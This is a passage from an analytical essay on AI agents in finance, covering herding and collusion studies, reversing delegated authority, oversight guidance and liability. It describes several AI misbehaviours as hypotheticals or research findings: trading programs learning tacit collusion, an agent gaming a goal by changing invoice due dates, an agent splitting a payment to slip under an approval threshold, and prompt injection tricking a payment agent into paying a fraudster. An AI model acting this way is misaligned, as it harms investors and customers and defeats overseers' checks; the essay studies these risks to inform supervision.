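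The experiment is good evidence about imitation, but agents' decisions can be correlated without it. Each trader in the experiment gets a separate hint. In a real market, a hundred agents running the same model may read the same company report or forged press release and all sell within a second. This wouldn't count as herding under the experiment's definition, because no agent copied another.

Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, studied how AI agents decide whether to leave a falling fund, a situation closer to a bank run. Several agents each own shares in a mutual fund and must choose whether to cash them in. An agent that stays may be worse off if the others leave. Some agents used Q-learning, in which a program tries actions repeatedly and keeps a score for each. Others were language models given a description of the situation.

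The Q-learning agents all withdrew their money, even when the fund's investments were sound. The researchers attribute this to the "hot stove effect". An agent that stays in the fund once and loses money scores staying poorly and stops trying it, so it never learns that staying usually pays. The language models never left a sound fund, but when the investments were middling, they failed to coordinate and their behaviour was hard to predict.

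The more worrying of the two results came from the older technology, Q-learning. The agents learned separately, but they all developed the same bad habit because they used the same learning method. A supervisor who asked only which company supplied each agent could miss that.

### Trading programs that learn to collude

In a panic, similar agents all sell. On quiet days they might also learn to avoid competing with each other, at other investors' expense.

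Suppose two traders both know that a share priced at £100 is really worth £110, and every 1,000 shares they buy raises the price by £1. If each tries to maximise its own profit, each buys about 3,300 shares, the price rises to about £106.67 and each makes about £11,100. If each buys only 2,500, the price rises to £105 and each makes £12,500. Both do better by holding back, but either could make about £14,100 by buying 3,750 while the other buys 2,500. North and South had the same kind of incentive to abandon restraint, and both did so.

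In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji simulated a market in which programs with private information learned to trade by trial and error. The programs learned to trade less aggressively and earned more than competing traders would have, even though nobody told them to cooperate and they could not communicate.

The programs came to collude in two ways. When few other trades disturbed the price, each program could infer its rival's behaviour from it. Each learned that if it bought heavily, its rival would later do the same, and it would lose more than it had gained. When many other trades disturbed the price, collusion came from a learning bias instead. A program that bought heavily and lost money through bad luck treated heavy buying as a mistake and stopped, rather like the agents in the fund experiment. Because both programs had this bias,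 both came to trade cautiously and profited from it.

Investors who sell at £105 instead of £106.67 lose the difference. The price is also less informative, because £105 is further from the true value. This harm is a steady loss rather than a crash, although Jonathan Hall of the Financial Policy Committee has mentioned both. Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, reported his warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity.

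It's unclear how well such learning would work outside a simulation. The programs practise for a great many rounds in a market whose rules never change. Real traders face new rivals, new regulations and surprising news, so what a program learned about last month's competitor may no longer apply.

### What a simulated market can and can't settle

Central banks are now building their own simulations. On 4 June 2026, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, announced a joint project with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. *Project Logos* (BIS, 2026) describes a simulated market where agents built on language models will act as portfolio managers and central banks can watch how they behave. The BIS is concerned that shared models could make decisions more similar. It lists the project as ongoing, so there are no results yet.

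The work may also help officials decide whether markets need new circuit breakers for faulty AI models, The Business Times reports.

A simulation can show that something is possible and how it happens. It can also compare designs under the same conditions, which nobody could do on a real market such as the London Stock Exchange. Researchers could run a simulated market with 100 agents on one model, then run it again with the agents spread over five models, and apply the same shock each time. If prices fell 10% in the first run and 9% in the second, having a variety of suppliers would protect the market much less than people assume.

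A simulation like this can't show how often a crash will happen. The agents have no clients, no boss and no money of their own to lose, and the programmers choose how strongly prices respond to sales, which largely determines k. Cipriani and Guarino published their experiment in 2009, so a language model's training data may include descriptions of it and of the answer considered rational. Whether the models in Hansen and Lee's study herded depended on their instructions. Findings about language models therefore apply to the particular models and prompts tested, and firms will change both.

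Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, lists what a good simulation should vary, including how different the agents are, how directly their decisions turn into trades, how concentrated their infrastructure is and how much supervisors can see. Gong argues that these factors matter more for the system than how intelligent the models are. That is plausible, given how differently the agents in the fund experiment behaved, but Gong's own data are not a test of the full model.

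### Agents that buy in a panic

Agents could also calm markets. A language model that relies on its own information and stays in a sound fund would help in a panic. If its owner allows it, it can also buy when frightened sellers have pushed prices too low.

In the market where k was 0.8, a 2% fall became 10%. If that market also has agents that buy £0.3 billion of shares for every 1% that prices fall, they offset part of the selling. This lowers k to 0.5, and the same 2% fall becomes only 4%.

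But those agents need money and permission to buy. Suppose their firms cap their purchases at £0.9 billion in total. They reach the cap when prices are down 3%, and prices end up falling 5.5%, which is still much better than 10%. After a first shock of 5%, prices would fall 25% without the buyers and 20.5% with them, so the capped purchases prevent a much smaller share of the fall when the shock is large. Danielsson and Uthemann also expected AI to calm small shocks and worsen large ones, though for a different reason.

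Permission limits that protect a firm can weaken the market. A firm could sensibly stop its agent from buying during a crash, just as many trading firms withdrew from the market during the flash crash. To steady prices, an agent would need more financial authority than most firms would want to give it, and its firm would bear the loss if the agent misjudged the shares' value.

For now, few firms give agents authority to trade. Barr, who warned in November of herd-like trading by AI models, also noted that firms don't yet widely use generative AI to trade autonomously. St. Clair (2026) reports in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* that traders agree, partly because agents could go rogue and partly because relationships between people still matter in their work. In the Federal Reserve's latest survey on financial stability, 87% of contacts named AI as a salient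 risk. According to CNA, they pointed to cyberattacks, complex financing of AI companies and a fall in share prices if AI earnings disappoint.

In its November assessment, the Financial Policy Committee examined what could happen if many AI agents respond to similar information or interact across institutions, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

Firms' decisions can become correlated well before the firms give AI agents authority to trade. Breeden said investors already use AI for research. If analysts at a hundred funds ask the same model whether a company's debts look dangerous, they may all get the same wrong answer, and a hundred portfolio managers may then sell by hand. Unless the managers apply their own judgement, r is as high as if the agents had traded by themselves. But the selling would take an afternoon instead of a second, which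 leaves time for somebody to read the accounts and start buying.

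## Whether delegated authority can be taken back

An administrator can revoke an AI agent's access in seconds, but someone then has to do the agent's work. If the firm no longer employs anyone who knows how to steady a market or catch a bad payment, it will soon restore the agent's access.

### One firm tries to withdraw

Suppose fraudsters trick the payment company's agent into making a series of false payments, and the directors decide that a person must again approve every payment. The agent now sends 10,000 payments a day, while three clerks check a sample. At two minutes per payment, the company needs 42 reviewers, 39 more than it has. If it can hire and train four a month, filling those positions will take almost ten months. Until the first recruits arrive, the three clerks can approve 720 payments a day, and the other 9,280 have to wait.

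Clerks who checked invoices all day took two minutes on each one. If the current clerks are out of practice and need four minutes, the company needs 84 reviewers, and it would discover this only when it tried to return to human review.

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes a firm that had used software to account for equipment and other long-lived assets. When the firm dropped the software, its accountants found that they no longer understood the work well enough to do it themselves. Their loss of understanding had gone largely unnoticed while the software worked. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, a 2026 preprint on replacing staff with AI, argues more generally that visible output can hide a firm's dependence on human review and training.

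Doctors have shown a measurable loss of skill after their centres adopted AI. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) examined colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres. Doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before their centres introduced an AI aid and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods rather than randomly assigned groups, so a change in patients or workload may explain part of the drop.

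Some skills last longer than others after a task is automated. Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 airline pilots in a simulator and switched off the automation. The pilots still handled the controls fairly well, but many had trouble keeping track of where they were and what to do next. Reviewing payments is more like keeping track of a flight than handling the controls, because it is mostly noticing when something doesn't fit.

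A firm also needs beginners to learn the work. Sisodia warns that AI can weaken apprenticeship if it improves a beginner's output faster than the beginner's own ability. A junior analyst whose AI-assisted drafts look good from the first week may never learn to recognise a bad one.

Most British banks probably still have the staff to do the work that AI agents would take over. SaaScada, which sells core banking software, surveyed 150 innovation leaders at UK banks in March 2026. According to The Paypers' *SaaScada finds UK banks unprepared for agentic AI*, between 37% and 42% of banks still rely heavily on manual work for tasks such as standing orders and interest payments, and only 10% to 13% fully automate them. SaaScada presents this reliance on manual work as a weakness, but it also means these banks could immediately do the work without an agent.

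That may change within a few years. In a survey of more than 1,000 executives at American financial firms by the accounting firm PwC, almost eight in ten expected their workforce to shrink by at least 20% over five years, according to Cyprus Mail's *Financial firms face AI workforce gap as job cuts loom* (2026). Only half of the firms that had begun to model their future staffing had examined how changes to their processes would affect it. McKinsey's survey showed that executives have overestimated AI's effect on jobs before.

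### Speed, records and suppliers

Some payment services leave no time for a person to review an invoice. Banks in the euro area, for example, must offer instant payments that arrive within ten seconds at any hour.

The payment company can also replace the agent with a fixed program that pays regular suppliers at known bank accounts, and have people approve the rest. Companies used such programs long before AI agents. If the program handles 85% of the 10,000 daily payments, people have to approve the other 1,500, which takes seven practised reviewers instead of 42. The company loses this option if it stops maintaining the program.

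Whoever takes over from the agent also needs to know what it was doing. The bank statement shows which invoices it paid, but not that it held one back because the goods arrived broken, or promised another supplier payment by Friday. Asking the agent may not help. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) points out that a language model can give a plausible explanation that has no necessary connection with how it reached its decision. In SaaScada's survey, only 12% of respondents were very confident that their bank could explain and justify AI-driven decisions to regulators.

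However, a clerk who takes over from an agent needs the facts of each open case more than an account of the model's reasoning. A firm can require the agent to record disputes and promises as they arise, in a log that the agent can't later edit. But in October 2026 the FCA reported gaps in auditability and documentation at firms that lacked a structured way to test and approve AI, according to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*.

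The company may find its supplier hard to leave too. An exit plan sets out how a firm would leave a supplier while keeping its own services running. Lewis Silkin reports that only a minority of firms in the 2026 UK survey had tested theirs, although firms classed many of their cloud suppliers as both highly critical and difficult to replace. Wraight (2026) reports in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* that 40% of respondents rate critical dependence on third parties as a high or severe concern now, and 63% expect to do so within one to three years.

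An exit can fail even after long preparation, as it did at the British bank TSB. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers' records off the systems of its former owner, Lloyds. Online, telephone and branch services broke down, and TSB did not return to normal until December. Regulators fined it £48.65 million in 2022.

Tests by individual firms can also be falsely reassuring. According to the Bank of England's minutes, members of the AI Consortium discussed how a concentrated supply of computing power could limit firms' ability to respond when a widely used AI service fails. If fifty firms all name the same second supplier in their exit plans, each can pass its own test, but the supplier may not have the capacity to take on all fifty at once. And a firm that moves its agent to another supplier has shown only that it can replace the supplier, because the agent still holds the same authority.

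### The cost of withdrawing alone

A firm that solves all these problems can still lose money to its rivals if it takes back authority alone. In the earlier game, North and South each earned £8 million a year once both had delegated. If only North withdraws, its annual earnings fall to £6 million and South's rise to £13 million. North also has to pay a one-off sum of, say, £10 million for hiring, training and software, which is £2 million a year when spread over five years.

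Suppose North learns that its agent's errors will cost it an extra x million a year. If it had known this at the start, it would have refused to delegate whenever x was above 2, because 8 − x would then be less than 6. Having delegated, it withdraws only if x is above 4, because holding back now leaves it with 6 − 2 = 4. If x is between 2 and 4, North keeps an agent that it would not have installed at the start. Economists call this dependence on the starting point hysteresis.

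Withdrawing together is easier, but each bank still has to pay the one-off cost. Each would go from £8 million a year back to £10 million, and over five years that gain would only just cover the £10 million cost of going back. If going back cost £15 million, neither bank would want to do it, even with a binding agreement. Two banks that could easily have agreed to wait in the first year may therefore find in the fifth that an agreement to withdraw would not benefit them.

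How much business a real bank would lose is unknown. In PwC's survey, 70% of executives said their company was already moving faster to remain competitive, but 77% said most of their AI investments produced no measurable return. A firm gives up little by abandoning an investment that earns nothing. PwC advised firms to set financial targets before adopting AI, rather than adopt it because competitors do.

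### Why a general halt is dangerous

If no firm wants to withdraw its agents alone, a government could order all firms to stop theirs at the same time. That would remove the competitive disadvantage of withdrawing, but banks depend on payments from each other to make their own, so a simultaneous stop could disrupt payments between them.

Suppose ten banks each have to pay out £10 billion today, spread evenly over the other nine. Each starts with only £1 billion in cash, which is enough on a normal day because the money that comes in goes out again. Then four of the banks switch off the agents that send their payments, and have nothing ready to replace them. These four still receive money. Of every pound that the other six pay, four ninths goes to a bank that no longer passes it on. The six banks run out of cash after paying

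£6 billion ÷ 4/9 = £13.5 billion

although they owe £60 billion. Switching off agents at four banks would therefore also stop more than three quarters of the payments from the six banks that left everything running. To prevent this, the central bank would have to lend the six nearly £21 billion that day.

Something similar happened in November 1985, when a software fault stopped the Bank of New York from passing on government bonds that it had already paid for. The bank had to borrow about $23 billion overnight from the Federal Reserve. Trading firms did similar harm when they switched off their systems during the flash crash.

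A general halt would do much less damage today. Few UK firms let agents initiate payments, and those that do presumably still have other ways to pay. The danger grows as agents handle more payments and firms retire their older systems.

### "Gradual Disempowerment" applied to finance

Some researchers expect the same difficulty in society as a whole. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of the economy, culture and the state through many small handovers to AI, even if no AI system ever seizes power.

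They begin with the reasons institutions serve people. People steer institutions on purpose, for instance by voting or choosing what to buy, and institutions also need people's labour. A bank that wants to cheat its customers needs employees to do it, and some will refuse or complain. At Wells Fargo, staff under pressure to meet sales targets opened millions of accounts that customers may never have authorised, and other employees told a newspaper. So the need for human labour is a safeguard, but at Wells Fargo it was slow and weak.

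Competition then replaces that labour. In the paper's account, firms that keep strict human oversight lose out to firms that give AI more control, companies invest less in human skills, and some markets become too fast for people to take part. Electronic trading fits this description well, but lending and payments fit it less well so far, because returns from AI are uncertain and most agents only advise.

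People then have less influence over decisions they still have the legal right to make. Suppose a bank's directors want to stop lending to a harmful but profitable business. Their AI agents forecast that this will cost £50 million a year. No one at the bank can check the figure or run the lending department another way, so the directors drop the idea. They still had the right to stop the lending, and the agents may have told the truth.

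Kulveit and colleagues add that institutions already reward some things that harm people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively. An agent told to raise fee income could target the customers least likely to complain. Institutions also influence each other. For example, a company can use its wealth to obtain favourable laws, which make it wealthier still. People could eventually lose the ability to command resources or change outcomes, which Kulveit and colleagues consider an existential catastrophe.

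*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, a 2026 paper in favour of taxing AI, compares reliance on AI taxes to reliance on oil. A government funded by oil doesn't depend on its citizens' work, so it has less reason to look after them, and the same might happen if most tax came from AI. The paper oversimplifies the comparison. It wrongly describes most citizens of oil states, including Saudi Arabia and Oman, as living in abject poverty. Norway also has great oil wealth and remains a democracy, but it had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, which supports the paper's advice to make the rules early.

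This argument rests on incentives and history, and nobody has measured such a loss of influence in finance. The final step, to permanent disempowerment, is also much larger than the others. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that it requires people both to lose their influence and to permanently lack any realistic way to restore it. People could lose their influence over a bank for years and still have a way to restore it, because a new owner could hire new staff.

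### Owners, laws and loyal agents

Human ownership of firms may not be enough to return authority to human managers. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper, proposes a kind of company that AI agents would run and people would own. It answers the worry that people would lose power partly by noting that owners have no natural wish to let an agent spend the company's assets on its own aims. This is a good reason to expect owners to dismiss a disloyal agent if they notice the problem, but a weaker reason to expect them to go back to human managers, since they could appoint another agent. Ownership also does nothing for people who own no shares.

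Governments can also require that a person make certain decisions. EU data protection law already gives people a general right not to be subject to significant decisions made by software alone, such as the refusal of a loan. Such a rule applies to all competitors, so no bank loses customers by obeying it. But governments can also loosen these rules, as Britain did with its version in 2025. *Gradual Disempowerment* implies that firms grown rich on AI will press for further loosening. The person who decides may also just approve whatever the software suggests, as many testers of coding agents did.

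The objection that agents could strengthen the people they serve is harder to answer. A loyal agent could read a 300-page annual report for a small shareholder, find an overcharge on a pensioner's account, or help the bank's directors test that £50 million forecast. *Gradual disempowerment*, published by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, replies that people could lose control even if no AI system schemes or seeks power. In the game between North and South, for instance, perfectly loyal agents would advise both banks to delegate, and both would end up worse off. Loyalty does solve many problems within a single firm, however, and these may be more common than problems between principals.

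*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) disputes a different assumption, that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose influence. There is some reason to doubt this in finance, because AI development needs enormous investment. If badly supervised agents caused bank failures or a market crash, investors would have less money to spend on AI and more reason to fear it. That could slow the transfer of authority to agents, but only after the damage had occurred.

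### Firms that changed their minds

In the best-known reversal, the Swedish payment company Klarna restored its customers' access to human staff while giving its AI assistant more work. In early 2024 Klarna announced that the assistant was handling two thirds of its customer service chats, the work of 700 full-time staff. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that too much attention to cost had lowered quality, and Klarna began recruiting people so that customers could always reach one. By November 2025 the assistant was doing the work of 853 staff, according to the company.

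In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice system. The finance workers' union challenged the decision, saying that calls were rising and managers were answering phones. In August the bank apologised and let the staff keep their jobs. It could reverse the decision within weeks largely because they hadn't yet left.

Reversing was easier for both companies because they had used AI for customer service, where staff are fairly easy to find and train and one bad conversation rarely loses much money. Neither had given an agent authority to commit large sums. Still, the two cases show that customers, unions and disappointing results can lead a firm to change course even in a competitive industry. Many large banks have also refused to let AI make trades or to admit customers' outside agents, which is much easier than withdrawing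 that authority later.

A firm that has never practised switching an agent off could spread a fault while rushing to stop it, as Knight Capital's engineers did.

### What makes delegation reversible

Delegation is reversible in practice if a firm can resume the work without the agent before the interruption does serious harm. The payment company's customers might tolerate a two-day delay. The company can therefore withdraw its agent's authority if a fixed program and seven reviewers can take over by the next morning, but not if it needs ten months to hire people, even though it can cancel the agent's login at any time.

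Supervisors could measure most of what this depends on:

| What withdrawal requires | A measurable sign |
|---|---|
| People with the skill | The share of a normal day's work that staff complete correctly without the agent in a yearly drill |
| A slower process that still runs | Hours from switching the agent off to normal service |
| Usable records | The share of the agent's open cases that a clerk can finish from the log alone |
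| A replaceable supplier | The date and result of the last full exit test |
| Customers who will wait | Business lost during a trial at the slower speed |
| Other firms that keep paying | The share of all payments that would stop if one widely used model went offline |

A trend would reveal more than a single result. If staff complete 90% of the work without the agent one year, 70% the next and 45% the year after, the firm is losing its ability to take the work back, even if the agent has made no mistakes and its limits haven't changed. A firm with a poor result can still have its older clerks teach the new ones, but only until the older clerks leave.

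The last row needs figures from many firms because no single bank can see how much of the system depends on one model. A bank that passes all its own drills may still be unable to pay if the banks that owe it money fail theirs.

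## Controls inside the firm and rules on who pays

A firm that keeps trained clerks and tested exit plans pays for them every year, and its customers rarely notice. Authorities can push firms to do more by describing how they should control their agents or by deciding who pays when an agent causes a loss. Controls mostly affect how a firm delegates, while rules on who pays can also affect whether it delegates at all. That matters more if competition is pushing firms to delegate too much.

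### Twelve practices that nobody has to follow

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of financial authorities from the world's main economies, published a draft of *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* for consultation on 10 June 2026. The draft contains 12 practices. Four deal with a firm's board and the organisation as a whole, six with particular uses of AI, from choosing a model to human oversight, and two with cyber risks and outside suppliers.

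The FSB's sound practices are not binding. The FSB offers them as a "menu" and doesn't intend them as an international standard, and small firms may use only the ones that suit them. But it strongly encourages boards to consult them. Skadden's *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) predicts that they will influence how supervisors work, so a bank that ignores them may have to explain why.

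The draft recommended limits on what agents may do and human approval for their high-risk actions, such as transactions above a set size, according to CNA's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*. People can't review everything an agent does, so the threshold has to pick out the payments that matter most. Suppose 100 of the payment company's 10,000 daily payments exceed £20,000 and carry 60% of the money. Checking every payment would take 42 people, but one person can check these 100 in a morning.

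The threshold should apply to the total paid to each recipient in a day. Otherwise an agent that has to pay a £57,000 invoice quickly could split it into three payments of £19,000, and nobody would see any of them.

According to The Asian Banker, the draft also described six models of oversight and, for agents, favoured "human-in-command", in which people set the boundaries instead of approving each decision. The FSB expects that as agents multiply, other AI systems will monitor them and alert people when one acts outside its boundaries.

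The FSB's consultation draft said firms could adapt their personnel procedures and treat agents as "synthetic employees". The comparison has some use, since an employee has a manager, a job description and a login that is revoked when they leave. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the final version of 15 October dropped the idea and warned that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. For example, an agent told to reduce the number of overdue invoices might change the due dates, which an employee would know not to do. The final version also calls for clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask a person. InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026) adds that the amount of oversight should depend on what is at stake and on how autonomous, complex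 and explainable the system is.

Each firm sets its own triggers, so a firm under pressure from a faster rival can raise its threshold from £20,000 to £100,000 and still claim to follow the practices if it can give a risk-based reason. The FSB's final report gives it an argument for doing so by warning about "the risks of not adopting AI such as reduced competitiveness", as quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026). That risk is real for a single bank, but a board that takes it seriously will feel more pressure to delegate.

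### Which agent, for whom, with what permission

When a payment goes wrong, someone first has to find out which agent made it. Suppose 30 agents at the payment company share one login. The bank's record shows that the company sent £18,000 to a fraudster, but not which agent sent it, so the company has to stop all 30. Knight Capital's staff had a similar problem with their mixed account.

A traceable payment needs a record of at least:

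- the agent, with its own identity and the version of the model it was running
- the principal it acted for, and the named person who gave it authority
- its permission at that moment, including the limit, the allowed recipients and the expiry date
- the instruction it received, and which person or agent sent it

A record of each step matters when agents instruct each other. If three agents work in a chain and each is right 80% of the time, the chain is right only about half the time. Ian Phoenix of the FCA raised this problem, citing Gartner, according to GFTN's *The Governance of Agentic AI and Frontier Models in Financial Services*. Without the record, nobody can tell which of the three agents to repair or whose supplier to blame.

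An agent should also be unable to pass on more authority than it has. The treasury agent's four payment agents should all draw on its own £10,000 limit, and the bank's computers should enforce the total.

The Responsible AI Institute complains that firms have no common way to classify agents and define what they may do, so each has to improvise. The FCA's planned framework for identity and delegated authority could provide a common approach.

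Traceability alone does little to discourage delegation and may well encourage it, since banks that refuse customers' agents today do so partly because they can't tell who sent them. But no rule on who pays can work without traceability.

### The manager who answers for the agent

British law also makes individuals answer for what their firms do. Under the senior managers regime, which began with banks in 2016, each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can fine or ban the manager, but it must show that he or she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 for not properly supervising the supplier in the bank's failed move to new systems.

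Phoenix said that accountability stays with the board and senior management however much autonomy a firm gives an agent. Identifying which manager is accountable can be harder. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that many people may be involved in approving an AI tool and keeping it running. The FCA and PRA don't want a separate senior role for AI, so attention will probably focus on the chief operations officer. At the payment company, though, three managers helped widen the agent's authority.

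The regime gives the person who decides less reason to refuse an agent more authority if she has documented tests and approvals. Suppose a manager would earn a £50,000 bonus by widening an agent's authority, the chance of a serious failure is 5%, and a sanction would cost her £2 million in fines and lost earnings. If she has tested and documented nothing, the regulator would find her at fault in 60% of such failures, so her expected cost is £60,000 and she refuses. If she has a thick file of tests and approvals, the regulator would find her at fault in only 10%, so her expected cost is £10,000 and she goes ahead.

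The file may be worth having, because good tests find faults. But in this example the chance of failure is still 5%, and only her exposure has changed. What counts as reasonable probably also depends on what other firms do. If every bank lets its agents pay £100,000 without approval, a manager who allows the same is much less exposed than the first manager who did.

### What the FCA found, and near-misses

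The FCA published its first observations on good and poor practice with AI on 19 October 2026. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026), they include 20 short case studies, which create no new requirements.

Some firms deployed AI tools before deciding how to control them, National Law Review reports, and when risks appeared, staff had no clear way to raise them or challenge a decision. Adding governance later left gaps in accountability. The FCA wants human oversight to be meaningful rather than a box-ticking exercise. In one of its better examples, an independent ethics panel reviewed proposed uses before the firm deployed them, according to The Paypers.

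The FCA didn't say how many firms had done well or badly, so the case studies can't show how common the poor practice is. They also can't show whether competition caused it. A firm may skip governance because a rival is ahead, or because nobody thought of it.

Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) predicts that the FCA will ask more of firms as their AI becomes more autonomous. If so, the guidance slightly discourages firms from giving agents more autonomy, even though it contains no new rules. A firm may leave an agent at bounded action because moving it to conditional autonomy would mean more testing, monitoring and questions from its supervisor.

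The FCA's rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near-misses, Legal 500 reports. A near-miss might be an agent that tries to send £90,000 to a fraudster and fails only because the bank's limit blocks the payment. No one loses money, so without a reporting rule no one outside the firm would hear of it. If 50 firms use the same model and each has one near-miss a year, the FCA would receive 50 reports and could warn all the firms about a problem each had seen only once.

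A firm that reports a near-miss bears the embarrassment, while most of the benefit goes to other firms. Aviation has the same problem. The American reporting system that NASA has run since 1976 deals with it by keeping reports confidential and sparing pilots some penalties for unintentional mistakes. The FCA will probably need something similar, because a senior manager who fears a ban has a strong reason to decide that a near-miss was not "significant".

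### A £190 mistake

Ana wants a coffee machine that grinds beans, and she authorises her agent to spend up to £200. The agent buys one for £190 that takes only capsules. The shop described the machine correctly and delivered what the agent ordered. The table compares the likely outcomes in Britain and the United States, and adds two variations. For the American column, the same amounts are in dollars.

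| What happened | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong machine for £190 | No refund from the bank, but Ana can usually return it within 14 days of delivery | No refund from the bank, and she can return it only if the shop's policy or state law allows |
| The agent spends £210 | The bank refunds her if the £200 limit was part of what she agreed with it | On a debit card, she may bear the whole amount |
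| A fraudster tricks the agent into paying him £190 | Unsettled | Unsettled |

Payment law in both countries mainly protects people against payments they didn't authorise. Under Britain's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorised if the customer consented to it in the way she and her bank agreed. Ana consented to payments of up to £200, so the bank did what she asked. Section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act also makes credit card companies share the seller's liability for goods costing more than £100. That doesn't help Ana either, because the seller didn't mislead anyone or break the contract.

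A general consumer rule, unrelated to agents or payments, limits Ana's loss. British consumers can cancel most online purchases within 14 days of receiving the goods, so she loses only the return postage if she opens the box in time. If the agent had booked a non-refundable hotel room for the wrong night, that right would not apply and she would probably lose all £190. The United States has no general federal right to return an online purchase.

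The two countries differ more when the agent overspends. Under the official commentary on Regulation E, the US rule covering debit cards and electronic transfers, a customer who gives her card to a relative or colleague is fully liable even if that person spends more than she allowed. Her liability lasts until she tells the bank to stop accepting that person's transactions. If an agent counts as such a person, Ana's limit protects her only if the bank or card network enforces it. In Britain, a payment of £210 would exceed her consent, and the bank would normally have to refund it. But if she had given the agent her password and mentioned the limit only in a chat, the bank could argue that it knew of no limit and that she had failed to keep her password safe.

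Several points remain open:

- Regulation E deals with transfers that a "person" other than the customer initiates, and it defines a person as a human being or an organisation. Software is neither. A court could treat the agent as Ana's own tool, or look to the company that runs it.
- British banks must reimburse most customers whom fraudsters trick into sending a bank transfer, up to £85,000. The rule assumes that the fraudster deceived the customer. In a prompt injection attack he deceives her agent, and she may not know that a payment took place.
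- Britain's authentication rules generally tie a customer's approval of an online payment to a specific amount and payee. Ana approved a range of amounts, and her agent chose the shop two days later.

Courts have little precedent to guide them. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court upheld trades that two automated systems had made at about 250 times the market price. To decide whether anyone had knowingly exploited a mistake, the court looked at what the programmer knew when he wrote the program. That test works for a program with fixed rules, but not for Ana's agent, because nobody at the company behind it ever thought about her coffee machine.

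### Three ways to share the loss

The law could settle these cases in several ways, each giving firms a different incentive to delegate. Suppose a company offers a shopping agent that runs on another company's model, and is considering removing the screen where customers confirm each purchase. Removing it would earn the company an extra 50p per purchase, because fewer customers would change their minds. But one purchase in 200 would then go wrong and, assuming the goods can't be returned, cost £190, an average of 95p per purchase.

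| Who bears the loss | Deployer's gain per purchase | What others lose | What the deployer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The deployer, even if it was careful (strict liability) | 50p − 95p = −45p | Nothing | Keeps the screen |
| The deployer and model supplier, half each | 50p − 47.5p = 2.5p | Supplier: 47.5p | Removes the screen |
| The customer | 50p | Customer: 95p | Removes the screen |

Removing the screen costs everyone a combined 45p per purchase in all three cases, but only strict liability leads the deployer to count the whole cost. Strict liability works like the charge that made North and South hold back, except that the amount the deployer pays rises and falls with the harm.

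Strict liability also gives a firm a reason to limit how much it delegates to AI agents, which a duty of care can't do. The economist Steven Shavell showed in 1980 that a firm that pays only when it has been careless will take proper care but may still do too much of the risky activity, because it doesn't pay for accidents that happen despite its care. For an AI agent, care means tests, logs and thresholds, while the amount of activity is how much the firm delegates. The senior managers regime is closer to a duty of care, since a manager who took reasonable steps isn't penalized.

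Sharing the loss also gives the supplier a reason to prevent errors, an advantage the table leaves out. Suppose the supplier could prevent four in five of the errors for 5p per purchase. If it bears half the loss, preventing them saves it 38p, so it will do so. The remaining errors cost 19p, so removing the screen now benefits everyone. Under strict liability for the deployer, the deployer would be willing to pay the 5p itself, because the improved model would be worth up to 31p per purchase to it. A large bank could probably negotiate this with its supplier, but a small company that accepts standard terms could not. A supplier that has to pay might also charge more to deployers that remove the screen, if it can tell which ones have.

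In Britain, the regulated firm currently bears most of the responsibility. Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) says the FCA refuses to let firms outsource responsibility to algorithms or vendors. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply from December 2026, make suppliers of defective software strictly liable, but only for harm such as injury or damaged property. They do not cover a purely financial loss like Ana's.

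Leaving losses with customers would discipline firms only if customers could see which agents make mistakes. Someone who buys one thing a week would suffer an error about once in four years, too rarely to compare two companies. But customers who never pay for errors have little reason to give clear instructions, and some who regret a purchase will blame the agent. A signed record of what Ana asked for would settle many of these disputes.

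### Careful firms and careless rivals

Firms often object that adopting controls puts them at a competitive disadvantage. Suppose a careful company spends 6p per payment on tests, logs and reviewers, and a careless rival spends nothing. Customers see only the price, so the careful company loses business.

Whether a rival gains by skipping controls depends on who pays for errors. Suppose skipping them saves the rival 6p per payment but causes an extra 15p of losses. If the rival must cover those losses, its payments cost 9p more than the careful company's. If customers bear the losses, or nobody can trace them to the rival's agent, its payments cost 6p less. Good liability rules therefore remove much of the careful company's disadvantage without requiring specific controls.

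Where liability fails, common minimum rules can serve the same purpose. If every company must spend the 6p, none can gain an advantage by avoiding it. FinRegLab (2026), an American research organisation, reported from a symposium that clear and effective rules could also increase people's confidence in AI and make markets more competitive. This is a good argument for common rules, but it depends on enforcement. If a supervisor checks a firm only once in ten years, a careless company is nearly as well off as it was before the rules.

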